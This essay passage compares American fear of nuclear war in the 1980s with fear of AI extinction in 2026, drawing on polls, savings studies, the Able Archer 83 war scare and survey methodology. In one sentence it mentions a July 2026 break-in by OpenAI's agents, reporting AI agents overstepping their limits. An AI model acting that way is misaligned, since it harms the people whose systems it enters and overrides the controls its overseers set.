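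| Gallup, October 2026 | Rate how important an issue was to their vote | Data-centre construction ("extremely important") | 30% |

Gallup's 1 percent and AP-NORC's 35 percent come from the same month. Many Americans evidently agree that AI matters when someone mentions it, but very few think of it first. A reporter could cite the 35 percent to claim that voters care about AI, or the 1 percent to claim that they don't. Neither number measures concern about extinction in particular, and some of the 35 percent were presumably thinking of jobs, electricity bills or their children's schoolwork.

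### What people voted about

AI did become an election issue in November 2026. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' anger over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, helped Democrats win control of Congress. Well-funded super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, had backed faster AI development but struggled to get their candidates elected.

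Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) more cautiously describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll, but not the most crucial issue. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

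These votes are weak evidence that people acted on a fear of extinction. CBS polling earlier in the year found that opposition to local data centres came from worries about the environment and resources. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed data centres in their area, so general dislike of AI played a part, but people can dislike AI without expecting it to cause extinction. Most Republicans also didn't want a data centre near them, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

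The data-centre vote does fit Jain's idea that people act on a danger once it reaches them. A resident can see a building site, go to a planning meeting and vote for a candidate who promises to stop it. People have no comparable way to see or act against extinction, which is also Fiske's point about efficacy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Respondents did not have to give anything up to say so, and the same was true of support for the freeze in the 1980s.

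Donations and protests would be better evidence, since they take money or time. It is hard to find figures on how many Americans have donated or protested because they fear extinction from AI.

### Saving less for a future that might not come

Economists had another idea for testing whether people acted on their fear of nuclear war, which was to look at how much they saved. People who doubt there will be a future have less reason to save for it, and saving is a private decision that doesn't depend on whether protest works.

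In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) argued that when the threat of war is greater, people plan less far ahead and so are less willing to put off spending. He added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving, including one based on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its editors think the danger has grown. He found that since 1948, Americans had saved less when the threat seemed greater.

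Slemrod then compared 20 industrial countries over 1981–84. Gallup's partners had asked people in each country to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10, and he used the share of those with an opinion who said 5 or more. In the simplest comparison, the private saving rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower where that share was 10 points higher. After he adjusted for income growth, the numbers of old and young people, public pensions and how many older men worked, the difference was 4.1 points.

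That is too large to take literally. If everyone had the same income and a tenth of the population became frightened enough to move from below 5 to above it, those people would have to cut their saving by 41 percent of their income to lower total saving by 4.1 percent of income. Americans were saving only 9.6 percent of their income. Other people may also have become more fearful without crossing 5, but they would have had to save much less to make up the rest.

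Slemrod's estimate also predicts changes over time poorly. By that estimate, the 23-point fall in Americans' expectation of world war between 1983 and 1989 should have raised their saving rate by more than 9 points, roughly doubling it, but no such rise occurred.

His result depended partly on how he weighted the countries. He counted large countries more heavily, which is reasonable if their averages are more reliable. When he counted all 20 equally, the estimated difference fell to 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it could easily have been chance. Dropping the United States, the most fearful of the 20 and one of the lowest savers, had little effect.

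Fear also didn't track the danger very well from one country to another. In the 1986 survey, 18 percent of West Germans thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, compared with 49 percent of Americans, although West Germany was a likely battlefield. Whatever makes some nations gloomier than others might also make them save less. Slemrod acknowledged that Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey had looked for the same pattern in several advanced countries in 1985 and found no consistent relationship between national saving and fear of war. Their result is the nearest thing to a failed replication of his study, though it came first.

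In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod compared individuals rather than countries, using telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, rather than running down their savings or borrowing. Their saving had also worsened, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. The relationship held after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

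This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but it's still a correlation. Controlling for psychological characteristics should remove some of the effect of general pessimism, but may not remove all of it. People who live for the moment might both save little and casually say that nuclear war is likely. Money trouble could also make people more pessimistic about everything, including war.

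Russett (1994) returned to national figures in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, using a newly compiled series of polls on nuclear war. Expectations of war reduced saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993, though apparently not all of it. Most of this research comes from Slemrod, Russett or both, but the economists Patric Hendershott and Joseph Peek also found that fear of war tended to reduce American saving. Fear of nuclear war probably lowered saving a little, but nobody has a believable estimate of how much.

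### Would fear of AI change what people do?

Economists do not seem to have done comparable studies of AI, testing whether people who expect it to end humanity save less, leave school earlier or choose different careers.

Such a study would be harder to interpret than the nuclear ones because AI gives people two reasons to change their plans. Someone who expects extinction has less reason to save, while someone who expects to lose their job has more. In 2026, 79 percent of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, far more than the share who call extinction likely. A student who drops a computing course because of AI is probably worried about finding work.

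Most people may also see extinction as too unlikely or too distant to affect their plans. In the 1980s, a 50 percent estimate of the chance of world war within ten years implied a risk of nearly 7 percent a year. If that rate continued, someone saving for a retirement 20 years away had only about a one-in-four chance of seeing no such war before then. Rethink Priorities' median estimate of a 15 percent chance of AI extinction by 2100 implies a risk of about 0.2 percent a year, or a 96 percent chance of no AI extinction over the same 20 years.

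A person with that belief should go on saving almost as before, so their saving is no evidence that they were insincere. Behaviour could be revealing only among the minority who expect extinction within ten years. A survey could ask them whether they are still paying into a pension.

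## What the absence of nuclear war shows, and where the two cases differ

About half of Americans thought in 1982 that a nuclear war was likely within ten years, and no war came. People often cite this as a reason to take little notice when the public says that AI might end humanity. That reasoning holds only if the public made a forecast and got it badly wrong, which the polls don't show, and if nuclear war and AI are similar enough for an error about one to tell us something about the other.

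### Forty-eight percent of people is not a 48 percent chance

The 48 percent that Moore gives for April 1982 is a share of people, and none of them had to state a probability. Forecasting tournaments often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 48 percent forecast of a war that never came would score 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score.

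Gallup's 1982 poll result is compatible with a wide range of true scores for the public. Of the people who took a side, 52 percent said war was likely. If "likely" means a chance above 50 percent, they could all have put the chance barely above 50 percent while everyone else put it at zero. The average would then be 26 percent, which scores 0.07. If they were instead all certain of war and everyone else put the chance just below 50 percent, the average would be 76 percent, which scores 0.58.

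Counting how many respondents were right also does little to show how well they judged the risk. Those who said war was "likely" expected something that didn't happen, but even a 60 percent chance of war leaves a 40 percent chance of none, and a single decade is little evidence of whether such an estimate was too high.

### What ten quiet years are worth

A decade without nuclear war is still evidence. Imagine two people in 1982, one who put the ten-year chance of war at 5 percent and one who put it at 50 percent. The first gave a quiet decade a probability of 0.95, and the second gave it 0.50:

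0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

The quiet decade therefore favours the first person's lower estimate by about 1.9 to 1. Someone who had thought the two people equally likely to be right should now be about 66 percent confident in the first. If four quiet decades count as independent tests, they favour the lower estimate by about 13 to 1 (1.9⁴), which raises that confidence to 93 percent.

| Ten-year chance of war compared with 5% | Odds in favour of 5% after one quiet decade | After four, if independent |
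|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 90% | 9.5 to 1 | About 8,100 to 1 |

Anyone who was nearly certain of nuclear war looks very wrong. But the lifetime estimates from Pittsburgh and Chicago in the 1980s imply a chance of roughly 10 to 16 percent over ten years, and one decade without nuclear war is very little evidence against a chance that low.

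The 13 to 1 ratio also needs more careful interpretation than the 1.9 to 1 ratio. It counts against the claim that every decade since 1982 carried a 50 percent risk, but Gallup's respondents never claimed that. They were talking about the years up to 1992, and the Soviet Union collapsed before that period ended.

The decades may also not be independent. Suppose the person who said 50 percent thought it equally likely that deterrence would prevent war forever or that it would fail and war would come within ten years. After one decade without war, this person would expect the next three to pass without war too. The four decades together would then favour the 5 percent estimate over the 50 percent estimate by only about 1.6 to 1.

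The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about AI, because it is relevant only if it shows that the public exaggerates catastrophes in general. Suppose the public typically put the ten-year chance of nuclear war at 15 percent, and someone thinks it equally likely that this was right or ten times too high. After a decade without nuclear war, their confidence that the public exaggerated should rise from 50 to 54 percent, which is a poor reason to dismiss what people now say about AI.

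Decades without a nuclear war didn't convince Americans that the bomb was harmless. In 1949, 59 percent told Gallup that its development had been a good thing. By 1998, only 36 percent said so.

However high the risk of extinction was, anyone able to look back will find that humanity survived. Philosophers dispute what follows from this. Some think humanity's survival is no evidence about the risk, because every observer would see it whether the risk was high or low. Others reply that it is still evidence, because humanity was more likely to get this far if the risk was low. The dispute hardly affects the 1.9 to 1 figure, since most nuclear wars would have left many people alive to observe them. It matters much more for the claim that humanity's survival so far shows that AI won't wipe it out.

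### How close war came in 1983

People can be right to fear something that never happens. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the early 1980s were, and much of the argument is about Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO staff rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces reacted far more strongly than usual, suspending all flights except intelligence missions for about a week and moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them.

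In May 1984, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders didn't see a real danger of imminent war and that their talk of such a danger was mostly propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the agencies' work, disagreed in a secret 1990 report. Jones, Blanton and Harper published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015).

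After reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". It also thought American officers had reduced the danger by not raising their own alert level in response to Soviet moves. But the officers had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what those moves might mean.

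One of those officers, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, read on November 5 that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany were on heightened alert, and advised his commander not to respond. A report in December added that another Soviet air force had prepared for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote in a memorandum that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known at the time everything he learned later. State Department historians quote the memorandum in an *Editorial Note* to a volume of diplomatic documents.

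*The War Scare That Wasn’t* (Miles, 2020) draws on archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that the world was never close to war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. East German officers had described the exercise in detail beforehand, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when leaders who feared a surprise attack would hardly have relaxed.

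The argument about timing is weaker than it looks. The board found that Soviet flights didn't resume until after November 10, and Perroots recalled photographs from about November 9 that showed fully armed aircraft on alert in East Germany. The Politburo's lack of interest is harder to explain away. Some who believe the war scare was real suggest that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill, discussed the exercise at his bedside instead. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and that most of the officials he would have summoned have since denied there was a scare. Those officials may not have wanted to admit to panic.

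The two sides are partly answering different questions. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, defends the view that the war scare was real. It accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch but argues that the confrontation made war by miscalculation more likely. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, published the objection that proof of what the Warsaw Pact feared has to come from the Eastern bloc, not from US Air Force intelligence. That's a fair standard for judging what leaders in Moscow believed, but an accident among armed aircraft could have happened without anyone in Moscow wanting a war. The State Department's historians consider the Soviet motives still unclear.

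A deliberate Soviet attack was probably never close in 1983, but nobody knows how likely an accident was. Even on Miles's account, people in power took that possibility seriously. Andropov told an American visitor in June 1983 that war might come through miscalculation. Americans who thought in 1982 that war was a real danger weren't foolish, but that doesn't mean "likely within ten years" was the right answer.

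The dispute also affects the arithmetic, because a decade without nuclear war is less reassuring if it included a narrow escape. Suppose that, among decades without a nuclear war, serious scares are twice as common when the chance of war is 50 percent as when it is 5 percent. (The factor of two is invented.) A scare would then cancel the 1.9 to 1 ratio. If Miles is right that there was no close call, the ratio remains 1.9 to 1.

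The public can't have been reacting to Able Archer, since it knew nothing of the Soviet alert, which even the president's daily intelligence briefings didn't mention at the time. Powell found that predictions of imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling by autumn 1983. If the board was right about the danger, Americans were growing calmer as war became more likely. People can only respond to dangers they hear about, so a fall in fear is not good evidence that a danger has shrunk.

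### Did fear help to prevent the war?

If fear of nuclear war made governments more careful, the lack of a war doesn't prove that people were wrong to be afraid. Disarmament activists have long claimed that public fear had this effect. An essay on E-International Relations, a website about world politics, credits the European peace movements and a change of Soviet leadership with defusing the conflict over missiles in Europe and opening the way to arms control. But it's hard to separate the two causes, because Mikhail Gorbachev might have wanted a treaty even without the protests.

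Some campaigners tried to turn fear into pressure on governments. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced the theory of nuclear winter, which held that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken the sky and freeze crops. Before the full scientific paper came out, he described the theory in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with 80 million readers, and said that it horrified him. He urged readers to write to Reagan and Andropov, and *Parade* offered to deliver the letters.

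Whether fear makes people act depends on the kind of fear. Powell describes a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who used surveys of American high-school seniors to separate "nuclear concern" from "nuclear despair". Students high in concern often worried about nuclear war. Students high in despair thought that annihilation was likely and that humanity probably wouldn't survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less interested and less inclined to take part.

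If public fear helped prevent a war, it probably came from people who worried about one rather than people who had resigned themselves to it. People in either group could say that war was likely, so a poll question about likelihood alone can't distinguish them.

There is more direct evidence that leaders were afraid. When Reagan learned in 1984 about the Soviet military activity of the previous months, he called it "really scary", according to Jones and colleagues. According to the National Security Archive, he also thought the Soviets might be scared of the United States and wanted to discuss it with them face to face. Miles, who rejects the war scare, still believes that a crucial force in preventing nuclear war was leaders' shared knowledge that it would be a disaster.

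Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, denied that reports of Soviet fear changed the president's policy. He said in 1988 that Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. McFarlane was there, but he also had a reason to describe the policy as a plan that worked. Fear of nuclear war probably made leaders cautious, but it is less certain whether the public's fear added much to that caution.

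Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can say that the warning worked, so the claim that fear helped prevent nuclear war needs evidence of what people did because they were afraid. Fear of AI hasn't yet had much chance to change policy, but it could. The Express Tribune reported that in Politico's September 2026 poll, 48 percent thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted development paused to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. If fear did help prevent a nuclear war, telling people to ignore their fear of AI because that war never came would be bad advice.

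### Known weapons and disputed mechanisms

People in 1982 knew how a nuclear war would kill, because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. They were mostly unsure whether leaders would use such weapons again. With AI, people, including specialists, disagree about whether extinction is possible, how it would happen and whether anyone could stop it.

Even if historians could prove that Americans in 1982 had overestimated the chance of nuclear war by a factor of five, that would be no reason to divide people's answers about AI by five. Americans in 1982 would have misjudged how leaders behave, which is a different mistake from the one people might be making today about what machines can do. For the same reason, proof that people in 1982 had been right wouldn't make AI extinction any more likely.

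The contrast is weaker for human extinction than for nuclear war itself. Hiroshima showed what one bomb does to one city, but no one had seen a nuclear winter. Sagan's team used models to predict that a 5,000-megaton war would bring temperatures of −25°C. Someone who feared in late 1983 that nuclear war would wipe out humanity was relying on a new theory about something that had never happened, much as people who fear extinction from AI are now.

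Nuclear war also differs from extinction in that people could survive it. A war in which each side dropped a single bomb would have made Gallup's "likely" answers correct, but nearly everyone would have lived through it. The 48 percent who told Gallup in 1982 that war was likely may include people who expected humanity to recover, so that figure doesn't show how many Americans expected the end of the world.

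Governments can also learn from nuclear scares, as the board tried to do about six years after Able Archer. They can learn from smaller AI accidents too, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but not from an extinction. People may therefore not find out whether their fear of AI was justified until it is too late to act.

### Slow missiles and fast software

NATO decided in 1979 to put new American missiles in western Europe, and the first ones arrived in late 1983. Voters had four years to learn about the missiles, argue over them and march against them. People were worried about largely the same weapons at the end of that period as at the start.

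AI capabilities change within months, and many people have trouble keeping up. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

The past is therefore much less reassuring about AI than about nuclear war. Multiplying the odds of getting through each of four decades without nuclear war makes some sense, because the superpowers had huge arsenals throughout. The same calculation makes no sense for AI, because the years since ChatGPT came out tested only the systems that existed then, while most people who fear extinction are worried about more powerful ones. A safe year with a weaker system is some evidence that its developers can control it, but much less evidence that they could control its successor.

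Polls on AI also go out of date faster than polls on nuclear war did. Someone who told YouGov in 2023 that AI was unlikely to end humanity may have been judging a chatbot that made silly mistakes. The same person could give a different answer in 2026 without having been wrong in 2023.

### Warnings from the people who build it

Many of the best-known warnings about nuclear war in the 1980s came from scientists and peace groups who had nothing to gain from selling missiles, while some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the heads of companies that sell it. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Twenty-six percent thought the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important.

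People in the business also disagree about why AI executives give these warnings. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who attributes the warnings to fundraising, self-justification, a wish for attention and perhaps some ego. Paul Keary, who runs a consulting firm, told Axios that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern about what AI will do to society. Both explanations could be true of the same person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the responsible course is to build powerful AI with strong safeguards before less careful competitors do. He may well believe this, but the argument also appeals to investors, and his company raised $30 billion in February 2026.

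Sagan was surely sincere about nuclear winter, and he still hired a public relations firm to help publicize it.

Many Americans apparently think that AI's leaders are sincerely afraid of what they're building, but don't trust them to build it. About half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought the executives' warnings were sincere. Two weeks later, 74 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two polls had different respondents, so they don't show exactly how many people hold both views.

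Some of the warnings about AI come from the people who make it, so public fear of AI doesn't independently confirm what the experts say. If people fear AI because Amodei warned them about it, their poll answers reflect his opinion and aren't additional evidence. But fear was already common in April 2023, before the executives signed that year's extinction-risk statement, so the executives can't have caused all of it.

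A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, either. American officials faced a similar problem in 1984, when they had to decide whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack or were only trying to turn the Western public against the new missiles. Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow which it was. The intelligence agencies decided that the talk of an attack was mostly propaganda, and the board later criticized them for being too sure. Soviet leaders could have been afraid and still have used their fear as propaganda.

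### A danger that people use at work

Hardly anyone in 1982 had personal experience of nuclear weapons, whereas many Americans now use AI in everyday life. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that Americans' use of AI was growing even as their opinion of it got worse.

A respondent asked about extinction from AI may answer while thinking of a chatbot that helped with a letter, or of a colleague who lost a job to one. "Nuclear war" brought to mind only the catastrophe. This is one reason equal percentages in the two eras may not mean equal fear of disaster.

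It also makes the history of arms control a poor guide to whether fear will lead to limits on AI. The nuclear freeze would have required no sacrifice from its supporters, whereas a halt to AI development could deny people better versions of tools they use. But 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, so many may not think they'd be giving up much.

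### Interviewers then, opt-in panels now

Polling firms chose the respondents for the main Cold War surveys, and an interviewer usually questioned them. Many of the AI polls, including YouGov's and those by Rethink Priorities, used opt-in panels, whose members answered alone on a screen. People may be more willing to admit an embarrassing fear on a screen than to a stranger. They may also be more likely to click through without reading, particularly if they're taking the survey for the payment.

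Some respondents to opt-in surveys give answers that can't be true. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12 percent of adults under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which practically nobody has. Older respondents were less likely to claim this.

False answers distort a poll result most when few people hold the opinion being measured. Suppose 4 percent of a sample says yes to every question. They would make up almost half of the 9 percent who told Rethink Priorities that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, but less than a tenth of the 46 percent who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI.

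Careless answers may also explain part of the age gap in YouGov's second poll of 2023, in which adults under 30 were more worried than older people about AI, asteroids and aliens, but not about nuclear weapons. Someone who picks at random will express concern about half the time. Random answers therefore raise the figure for a danger few people worry about, such as aliens, and slightly lower it for one that most people worry about. But they can't push a figure above 50 percent, and 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, so many of them must have chosen "concerned" on purpose, though some may have chosen it for every item.

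Some AI polls avoid this problem because people couldn't volunteer for them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center used a panel recruited as a probability sample for its two 2026 surveys. Fox News drew the respondents for another 2026 AI poll from a national list of voters. Interviewers spoke to 751 by telephone, and another 250 answered online after getting a text message. Neither method is the same as the interviews of the 1940s and 1950s.

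The change in polling methods makes small differences between the two eras meaningless. Even if the questions had been identical, the two-point gap between Gallup's 48 percent and YouGov's 46 percent could come entirely from how the pollsters found respondents. The change matters less for comparisons within a series such as YouGov's, as long as the panel attracts the same sort of people and they answer with the same care each time.
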